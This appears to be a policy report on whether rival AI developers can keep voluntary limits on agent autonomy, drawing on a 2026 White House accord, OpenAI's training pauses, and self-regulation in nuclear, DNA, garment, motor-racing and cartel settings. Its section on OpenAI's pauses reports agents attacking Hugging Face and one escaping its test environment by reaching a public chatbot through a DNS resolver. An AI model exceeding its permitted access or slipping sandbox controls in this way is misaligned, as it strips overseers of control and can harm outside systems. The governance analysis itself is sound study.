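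1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

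The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no legal force, though it mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him saying that the companies would be "policing each other". The four layers do not really provide for that, because each company's own team, auditor and board would examine it, and none of the layers lets Anthropic inspect OpenAI.

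Signing the accord required little change from the six companies. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they had already adopted several of the practices. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

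The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by asking for an outside audit, but it does not define what a company must do to pass. The companies could set that standard at their regular meetings, where they could also negotiate a limit on agents if antitrust law allows it.

One step since then fits the third layer. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. It is doubtful that the accord prompted this. Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators in September, as part of Amodei's own plan, and OpenAI had other strong reasons to invite outsiders in after a summer of security failures. So far, there is little public evidence that the accord has changed any company's behaviour.

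### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI paused training twice and announced the first pause after it was over, so reports disagree on whether it paused in July, August or September 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its agents are attacking the AI company Hugging Face, and moves to stop them |
| Late July | First pause begins and lasts two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model |
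| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the first pause |
| 1 September | OpenAI classes Astra as Critical |
| 20 September | Another agent escapes its test environment |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses the escape and a second pause |

OpenAI's first pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Separately, the company stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, and let the jobs resume one by one as it secured them. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold on 18 August.

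The second pause was broader. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) describes how an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI then stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had strengthened its systems. Altman and Brockman were referring to this pause when they wrote in November of a competitive disadvantage. Altman's remark about the July attacks refers to the earlier pause.

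OpenAI's restraint with Astra also tested a written commitment. The company's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI first suspected that Astra had reached that level, it slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August, some Astra training met the new rules, but many other jobs remained paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating two weeks later.

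OpenAI kept this promise only if the new security rules met the framework's standard. OpenAI wrote both the promise and the standard, and also judged whether it had met them. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, eleven days after it could no longer rule that level out, OpenAI still planned to make the update but had not done so.

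Axios reported that OpenAI also slowed Astra's release to expand its testing and security first. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. So a frontier developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage without an agreement, which a simple prisoner's dilemma does not predict.

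But OpenAI stopped only after its own agents had caused harm, and OpenAI received much of the blame. That fits Tan's analysis, in which a firm is more careful when it bears the consequences of its own accidents. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks began. The known pauses were probably also short. Amodei estimates that the American developers are a few months apart, and two weeks is a small part of that gap.

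OpenAI has since proposed making some of this restraint routine. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. Members of an agreement could check whether such documentation exists, but they would have trouble judging whether its argument is sound, which is the same problem Westover raised.

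### Promises about agent autonomy

None of these commitments requires an agent to ask a person before it acts. The 2023 promise to test models listed "autonomous system control" among the risks to examine, but a company could keep that promise and still sell an agent that its tests had found to be highly autonomous. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence of testing for every risk on the list.

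In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI tracked "Model Autonomy" as one of the main risks. The 2025 version split this category up, and OpenAI kept only self-improvement from that category among the risks it tracks most closely. "Long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, became a subject for further research. OpenAI explained that its account of how this ability could cause severe harm was not yet mature enough.

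The framework's possible safeguards include some bounds on agents. OpenAI can argue that a model is safe because it has restricted permissions, or because people and other AI systems oversee it. These are close to the limits on Alder's agent, but the framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if Birch's agent cancelled nine orders every day, the harm would be far below that level.

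The accord's rule against entering other systems in unintended ways is closer to a limit on agents, because it concerns what a model does and not only how capable it is. The rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not Birch's agent, which places orders through the suppliers' websites as the suppliers intended.

OpenAI's September pause is the best example of a developer accepting a competitive disadvantage because an agent went beyond its limits. But OpenAI paused because the agent had reached the internet without authorisation, and that reason would not apply to Birch, which authorises its agent to buy without approval.

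On 29 September, however, OpenAI announced a new personal assistant and other products that Basu describes as making AI more persistent and independent in everyday life. The company's president signed the accord that same day, and the company had disclosed its second pause four days earlier.

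## Limits that held in other industries

Frontier AI developers have not signed a binding limit on agent design, so evidence that rivals can keep one has to come from other fields. Nuclear utilities, DNA manufacturers, clothing brands and molecular biologists have all kept limits, even though some of them could have gained by breaking them. For each case, it helps to ask what a violator would have gained and lost, how others would have noticed the breach, and what the state did. Because these cases were picked in hindsight for their success, they can show how a limit holds but not how often limits hold.

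### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since.

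INPO sets standards for running a nuclear plant, often stricter than federal rules, and checks whether members meet them. It does not limit how much power a plant produces. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. The commission found that INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four weeks preparing for the visit and writing up the results.

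INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president took the utilities' chief executives into a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A grade of 5 meant shutting the plant down. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

Poor grades also cost companies money, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees the grades and charges the best sites less. It requires the companies it insures to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) said that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, and that a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance.

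The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its grades from the public, but it tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported widespread failings at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, and eventually the NRC ordered the plant to shut. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission treats this as the moment INPO proved its power. But the NRC, not INPO, closed the plant, and the executives left in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.

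A nuclear utility could save money by cutting corners on maintenance and training, but it could seldom use the savings to take a rival's customers, because most utilities then sold power in their own territories at regulated prices. It also risked an accident that would turn the public against every other plant. The utilities were therefore in something close to an assurance game, in which no one gains much by defecting while the others cooperate. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, Rees credits self-regulation with a surprising success.

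Safety did improve. By INPO's figures, the typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

It is unclear how much INPO contributed to this, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Regulation also changed. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protest movements, followed by more rules and tougher enforcement after the accident. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers evidence that plants became safer once the industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had after 1954.

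Another explanation is that commercial incentives improved safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent producers, which faced no price regulation. A plant that is shut down has no power to sell, so its managers have a reason to avoid incidents. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected problems in the data and found a much smaller effect, which became insignificant when the analysis left out 2008 and 2009. Deregulation also began only in the late 1990s, so it can't explain the earlier gains. Regulation by the NRC is the more serious rival explanation. Its effect may be impossible to separate from INPO's, since plants took INPO's warnings seriously partly because the NRC could act on them.

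INPO has also missed problems. In 2002, after two decades of inspections, it reported on a degraded reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant and partly blamed the plant's safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial. INPO's coverage may also shrink soon. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says INPO has had little contact with some of the companies designing new reactors, many of them very small ones.

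### Screening orders for DNA

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. Three years later five manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check each order's sequence for dangerous genes and to check the customer. Together they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

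This limit resembles Alder's approval step because a member can still sell almost anything but has to screen the order first. A company that skips the check saves money and may win customers who dislike questions. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, points out that the temptation to skip screening grows as DNA gets cheaper, because the cost of screening an order stays about the same. If screening cost $5, it would add 1% to a $500 order but 10% to a $50 one.

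The consortium did little to look for breaches. EBRC reports that a company had to demonstrate its screening to join, but that nobody had to test it again. By 2022 the consortium had grown from five members to 23, yet its estimated market share was still around 80%. Yassif concludes that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. This is a rough guess because some outsiders may screen their orders, some members may screen badly, and market share is not the same as share of orders.

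Members probably kept screening because it was affordable and a scandal would have been expensive. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) adds that free and low-cost tools have helped the practice spread. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which introduced a free tool called the Common Mechanism, lists the cost of developing such tools among the barriers to screening.

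It is hard to show that screening DNA orders has made anyone safer. Nobody can count the attacks it prevented, and making a dangerous virus from purchased DNA takes skills that few people have. Test orders would at least show whether screening catches dangerous sequences. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal for 90% of providers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. They also want more than 80% of companies to screen, which is harder to achieve than 80% of the market because small firms count as much as large ones. They would keep some results vague so that an attacker can't work out which company might let an order through.

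For most of this period the American government offered only guidance, which it first issued in 2010. On 5 November 2026 the White House published a national policy with penalties (described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a tool that NIST has verified, and NIST will send them test orders. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

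The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. After 17 years of voluntary screening, major American manufacturers that already screen have endorsed a law that would require it across the whole market, and both houses of Congress have bills that could become that law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers.

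### Safer clothing factories in Bangladesh

Clothing brands had more to gain by cheating because they compete on price, and a structurally unsound factory can sew a shirt at least as cheaply as a sound one. Before 2013, brands relied on voluntary codes and private audits, which Claeson (2015) argues had failed more clearly in Bangladesh than anywhere else. That year, the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers, according to a London School of Economics blog post.

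More than 180 companies then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with 12 unions. Anner (2018) explains in *Binding Power* that signatories had to stop doing business with suppliers that remained unsafe. Three brand representatives, three union representatives and a neutral chairperson from the International Labour Organization governed the scheme. The Accord published its inspection reports and a list of the factories it covered, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020).

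The Accord also made brands help pay for repairs, with direct funding of up to $2.5 million per company. If a brand broke its promise, a union could take it to arbitration and enforce the decision in the courts of the brand's home country. Two cases ended in settlements. In the second, in January 2018, a brand agreed to pay $2 million for safety improvements at its suppliers and $300,000 to a union-run fund to support workers. The settlement kept the brand's name secret, so its reputation suffered little.

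The unions had a strong reason to pursue breaches because their members worked in the buildings. Alder and Birch would have only each other to pursue breaches, and each might overlook the other's if it planned one of its own.

Walmart, Gap and most other American retailers refused to sign the Accord. According to Dollars & Sense's *After Horror, Change?*, they objected to its binding terms and open-ended cost, and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance also sent inspectors and oversaw repairs, but without the Accord's binding terms with the unions.

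NYU Stern's *Three years after Rana Plaza* found that the Alliance had completed every planned repair at 24 factories, or 3% of its total, while the Accord had done so at 2 of its 1,667. These counts leave out partial repairs. Accord inspectors eventually found more than 122,000 violations, or about 73 per factory if the number of factories stayed roughly the same, and a factory that had fixed 72 of 73 would still have counted as unfinished. The Alliance also had only about half as many factories. The figures show that binding terms did not produce quick repairs, but not that a voluntary scheme works better.

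NYU Stern's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* concluded that both schemes had improved conditions in many factories but were not "panaceas". Anner credits the Accord's binding terms with changing how brands behaved. But the Alliance also made progress, and its members did similar work without those terms, which counts against this explanation. Independent inspections, the threat of losing orders and the fear of another collapse may have been enough to bring about the improvements. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Alliance worked alongside the Accord and would have looked bad if it had done visibly less.

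Both schemes depended on foreign buyers, which left gaps. In 2017 they covered only about 63% of workers in export garment factories, according to NYU Stern (2017). State support for the Accord came mainly from courts in the brands' home countries. By late 2014, the Bangladeshi government was rejecting a growing share of applications to register new unions.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape the laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to stop certain experiments. Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

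The voluntary moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days the scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause. A scientist who broke it might have gained a few months' lead, but getting credit for a discovery required publishing it, which would have revealed the breach to the colleagues whose respect the scientist wanted. An AI developer can profit from a secret training run without publishing anything. The new gene-cloning methods did attract some commercial interest, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one of the experiments that alarmed scientists also encouraged entrepreneurs. But no industry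 yet existed in which a company could lose its market because of a few months' delay.

According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 that grew out of the conference. This gave laboratories that relied on NIH grants a financial reason to comply, but not companies that took no federal money. The 2026 policy on DNA orders leaves the same gap.

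The pause gave scientists time to agree on precautions before many more laboratories took up the work, but there is no good evidence that it prevented an accident by itself. The dangers were hypothetical, and the postponed experiments might have been harmless. Scientists may have complied mainly because they expected the wait to be short.

### What the cases share, and how AI agents differ

The limits on nuclear plants, DNA orders and clothing factories governed how members did business, as Alder's approval step does, and all three lasted for years. The only limit that stopped work outright, as a pause in AI development would, lasted seven months. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they are somewhat more encouraging for an agreement on agent design than for one on the pace of development.

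The members also had little to gain by cheating, except in the clothing industry, where many brands accepted arbitration and shared control with unions. Fear of a common disaster helped in every industry. A regulator, court or funder outside the group could usually punish offenders. The DNA consortium went longest without this outside enforcement, and its members still face competitors that don't screen.

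Because AI agents change quickly, they would strain these arrangements. INPO visits a plant about every two years, while in the first payoff table Alder had to discover Birch's breach within four quarters. A reactor changes little between visits, but Birch could switch off its approval step the day after an inspection and restore it before the next. INPO itself stopped relying on visits alone in 2014, when it began to monitor plants' data continuously, according to its chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

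Secrecy is a greater obstacle to peer inspection for frontier developers than it was for utilities. Nuclear plants use a small number of known designs, so utilities can lend one another inspectors without revealing much confidential information. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling warned that this might not work for oil companies, whose rigs contain confidential technology. It would be even harder for OpenAI to let an Anthropic engineer spend two weeks examining its training methods. Checking an approval step requires much less access, because a tester can pose as a customer, as the reporter who ordered smallpox DNA did.

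Frontier AI developers also have more to gain from breaking a limit. A developer that secretly automated its own research might build a lead that its rivals never close, whereas no utility could have taken over the country's electricity supply by neglecting its training. None of the four cases tested a limit against an incentive that large. Birch's incentive is more ordinary, because its new customers can switch back.

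But Alder and Birch may lack the shared fear that held the utilities together. Place says that a significant event at any nuclear plant creates problems for the entire industry. If Birch's agent cancels nine orders, the suppliers will probably blame Birch, and Alder may even gain from it.

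## Limits that failed in other industries

### A horsepower limit that held on paper

An agreed limit can last for years without limiting much. From about 1989 to 2004, Japan's carmakers advertised no more than 280 metric horsepower (276 in American units) for the cars they built at home. According to a 2004 *Car and Driver* article quoted in The Autopian's *It Might Be Time for a Gentleman’s Agreement*, they mainly wanted to avoid a horsepower war in a country with a top speed limit of 62 miles an hour.

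Some of the cars were more powerful than their makers claimed. Nissan claimed 276 horsepower for the R34 Skyline GT-R, but Garage Dreams' *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?* reports that it generally produced 330 to 340 when measured on a dynamometer. The exact figure is doubtful because Garage Dreams is an enthusiasts' site and owners often modify these cars. But Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman’s Agreement Explained* also calls it an open secret that the agreement was "comical at best", and describes a limited-edition Subaru with 296 horsepower.

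This limit should have been easy to enforce by the reasoning of the payoff tables, because any rival could buy a Skyline and test it, making the detection lag close to zero. But a carmaker that complained would have invited tests of its own cars. It could more easily match Nissan by building a stronger engine and publishing the same power figure.

If its members wanted to keep horsepower out of advertisements, the agreement worked for about fifteen years. It seems to have been much less effective at making cars slower, though nobody knows how powerful they would have become without it.

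Japanese carmakers had already lost faith in their limit on engine power when Honda broke it in October 2004, though Honda usually gets the credit for ending the agreement. The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* says that in July that year the carmakers' association announced that it had found no link between speed and road deaths, and its chairman called for the agreement to end. European and American manufacturers, who had never signed, were by then selling much more powerful cars. Honda then launched the Legend, a luxury saloon, and advertised its engine at 300 metric horsepower (Honda, 2004). Other Japanese firms soon followed.

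Alder and Birch would repeat the carmakers' mistake if they promised only to *describe* their agents as needing approval above $20,000. Birch could publish that description and still add a setting that turns approvals off, and customers would soon hear about it. A clause limiting what members may sell is better, because outsiders can test whether the products comply. The testers should be people who are harmed when the limit fails, as with the unions in Bangladesh. For purchasing agents, those might be the suppliers.

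### Joining without improving

American chemical companies had a stronger reason to make their limit work. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the American public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

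The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

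King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members became cleaner. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. They then scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level, so a large plant in a dirty branch could still score well if it was well run.

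The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that did not. They also polluted more than similar firms. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the firms that most want to be members are those that least deserve to be. A poor performer gains more than a good one from looking like everyone else, and after an accident it can cite its membership as evidence that it was careful.

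Members of Responsible Care then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They therefore caution against saying that the program made its members worse, but are more confident that it didn't make members improve faster than other firms.

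Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but almost all of the acceleration came from firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards those firms. Lenox gave a simpler explanation in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), where he attributed most of the improvement to public pressure and more efficient production.

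The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. The codes also covered accidents and transport, where members could have made more progress. The statistical models explained very little of the variation between firms. But if the programme had worked well on pollution, ten years of data should have shown some effect, and King and Lenox found none.

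The industry replied in 2002 that it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King now counts Responsible Care as a reformed programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says his research with Lenox helped it to "achieve its promise", and that successful programmes often have third parties check compliance. He is not a neutral judge of a reform he helped bring about, and the emissions data in the original study end in 1996, too early to test the reform. The study is much stronger evidence that self-grading failed than that outside certification works.

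A "bounded agent" badge could attract the same kind of member. Birch, which has annoyed many suppliers, would gain more from it than Alder. If each firm graded itself, Birch could get the badge without changing its behavior. Suppliers would then no longer be able to tell the two firms apart, which would leave Alder worse off than if there were no badge.

### One sport, two spending limits

A Formula One team that secretly exceeds a spending limit can expect to beat the teams that keep it, because spending more makes its car faster. The teams were still cooperating in 2009, when senior managers from all ten appeared together to present a joint plan for the sport (Formula One Teams Association [FOTA], 2009). They also had a voluntary pact to control costs, the Resource Restriction Agreement.

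Ferrari and Red Bull, two of the strongest teams, left the Formula One Teams Association (FOTA) in December 2011 after its members failed to agree on cutting costs. According to RNZ, nine of the sport's twelve teams remained in the association. Sauber, which bought its engines from Ferrari, gave notice within a week. Pitpass' *Ferrari and Red Bull quit FOTA* (2011) reports that the teams had long mistrusted each other while appearing united, until the dispute over the cost-cutting agreement led to an open break.

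Besides mistrust, there was disagreement about what to limit. Both teams said they still wanted to limit costs, but Ferrari wanted different limits. In a statement quoted in Autosport's *Ferrari confirms FOTA departure*, it asked for stricter rules on aerodynamics, a new balance on testing and an extension to engines. Knowing exactly what every team was spending would not have settled that disagreement. Members of an AI agreement could have the same kind of dispute. The firm with the best model might ask for tight limits on autonomy, while its rivals ask for a cap on capability.

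Formula One tried again in 2021 with a compulsory spending cap run by its governing body, the FIA. The teams approved the rules unanimously. They submit their accounts to the FIA each year, and its officials decide which costs count. Red Bull broke the cap in the first year, according to the FIA's *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32* (2022).

| Red Bull's 2021 accounts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending that the team reported | £114,293,000 |
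| Costs it had wrongly left out or adjusted | £5,607,000 |
| Spending after the FIA's corrections | £119,900,000 |
| Cap | £118,036,000 |
| Overspend | £1,864,000 (1.6%) |

Red Bull calculated that it was £3.7 million under the cap. The FIA found thirteen kinds of error in the team's figures, for items such as catering, travel and apprenticeship levies. It did not accuse the team of acting in bad faith, and it acknowledged that correct treatment of a tax credit would have reduced the overspend to £432,652, or 0.37%. The two sides' totals differed by nearly 5%, even though a spending cap is about as measurable as a limit can be.

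Red Bull accepted a fine of $7 million and a 10% cut in its aerodynamic testing allowance for a year. BreakingNews.ie's *Red Bull fined more than €6million over breach of F1 financial rules* (2022) gives the fine as €6.9 million, more than three times the overspend of €2.1 million. But the fine did not count towards the next cap, according to Motor Sport's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing*, and a rich team can afford to pay. The testing cut was probably the better deterrent, because it took back some of the speed that the extra money might have bought. The settlement meant that the team could not lose any points from 2021, when its driver Max Verstappen narrowly won the championship.

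The penalty also came late. The FIA announced the breach on 10 October 2022, one day after Verstappen won the next championship, as Formula 1's *How the FIA Cost Cap story unfolded* records. A team that expected this delay could overspend in one season and benefit for most of the next. The FIA has not become much faster, since it completed its review of 2025 on 25 November 2026, according to Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach*.

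That review found Williams £627,000 over the cap. The FIA fined the team and cut its aerodynamic testing, and it fined Alpine for a reporting error (TheJudge13, *Williams & Alpine hit with FIA penalty*, 2026). The head of Williams, James Vowles, blamed a one-off corporate restructuring (Stanton, *Williams' £627,000 F1 Cost Cap Breach*, 2026). The FIA had found no team over the cap in the review of 2024.

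The compulsory cap has worked better than the voluntary pact. It has been in force for five full seasons, and the overspends by Red Bull and Williams were small. Enforcement may not explain all of the improvement, because the two limits are ten years apart and have different terms. But it removes one cause of the earlier collapse. Although the teams did not trust one another, they were willing to let an outsider check their accounts, so a team that suspects a rival no longer has to investigate or retaliate on its own.

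Teams must also accept the FIA's financial rules to enter the championship, and a team that refuses has nowhere comparable to race. An AI agreement would not have this power by default, so Birch could leave an agreement with Alder and keep selling agents. To get similar leverage, the members would need the backing of whoever controls access to customers, such as the operator of the marketplace where they sell their agents.

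### How long cartels last

Hand-picked cases can't show how often agreements among rivals survive. The best available base rate comes from cartels, in which competitors agree to raise prices or produce less. A cartel member's position is much like Alder's, because each member holds back as long as the others do and could gain by cheating.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed decades of research on legal and illegal cartels. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades.

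| Cartels studied | Average duration |
|---|---|
| International cartels of 1920–1939 that ended before the Second World War | 3.7 years |
| International cartels prosecuted in the 1990s | 5.4 years |
| Legal Japanese export cartels | 10 years |
| Cartels in 19 industries with detailed case studies | 14 years (median 6) |

More recent evidence from Brazil is similar. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* examined 120 cartels that the country's competition authority had punished by 2022. The cartels lasted four years on average, but about a fifth ended within three months.

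These averages are rough. The 3.7-year average in the table rises to 8.3 years if it includes cartels that were still running when war broke out. Researchers also study the cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records, so they may miss failed attempts that left none. And some cartels formally existed for years with little effect on prices, much as the horsepower limit remained in place after it no longer imposed any real restraint.

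Cheating ended fewer cartels than one would expect from the prisoner's dilemma. In the case studies, where the causes are clearest, new competitors broke up just over a third. Bargaining problems, such as disputes over how to divide the market, ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. In broader samples, cheating and disagreement together account for 24% to 59% of breakdowns, but those studies do not separate the two. Ferrari's complaints about what the Resource Restriction Agreement covered would count as a bargaining problem.

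For Alder and Birch, a third firm that never signed, or a market change that makes the original terms look unfair, is therefore at least as dangerous as a secret breach. Suslow found that unpredictable demand shortened cartels' lives, and other studies in the review link fast growth to shorter lives too. The market for AI agents is growing quickly and hard to predict, so a $20,000 threshold that suits both firms this year may suit only one next year.

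The cartels that lasted longest made cheating difficult. Many used a joint sales agency, a single office that sold every member's goods, so that no member could secretly offer a discount. An equivalent for purchasing agents might be a shared service that has to countersign every order above $20,000 from any firm's agent. Suppliers would refuse any order of that size without the countersignature, so Birch could no longer skip the approval step unnoticed.

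Successful cartels also planned for small breaches. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from a company that had sold less than its quota. American sugar refiners met every week to adjust their rules, and their trade association heard accusations of cheating, much as a court would. Members ignored or matched most violations instead of starting an all-out price war. In the payoff model, by contrast, Alder drops the limit for good after one breach. The threat of a permanent collapse may deter cheating in theory, but real firms make mistakes, as Red Bull's catering bill suggests, and an agreement that ends at the first one will not last long.

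*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though retaliation may be a symptom of failure, since a failing cartel has more cheating to punish.

Practice also helped Swedish brewers cooperate. They spent a decade in mostly unsuccessful talks before forming a cartel with better controls in 1894, and the cartel they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years. An early failure between Alder and Birch would therefore not prove that they could never cooperate.

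The comparison with cartels is misleading partly because illegal cartels have to hide from the state, so they can't take a cheating member to court or hire a public auditor. Companies in a lawful agreement on AI agents could do both. Japanese export cartels, which had their government's active support, lasted longer on average than the cartels in the other large samples, which gives some idea of how much legal status might help.

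But cartels also profit directly from restraint, because customers pay more when every member produces less, and the extra money gives each member a reason to stay. An approval step brings in no such money. The profit that Alder and Birch gained by complying in the first payoff table was invented. In a real market it would have to come from fewer accidents or less wasteful competition, and it might be much smaller. If the two firms made up the shortfall by agreeing to charge more for their agents, they would be running a cartel.

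## Choosing a legal form that antitrust law allows

Alder and Birch could also break antitrust law without discussing prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that, taken literally, this would outlaw almost any business contract. For example, a baker who sells his shop and promises not to open another nearby has restrained trade. English judges upheld such a promise in 1711 because it covered a limited time and area and made bakeries easier to sell.

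American courts mostly use one of two tests to decide which restraints are unlawful. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without considering the justification. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), most cases fall under the rule of reason. Defendants much prefer it, because under the per se rule they have almost nothing to argue once a plaintiff proves that the agreement exists.

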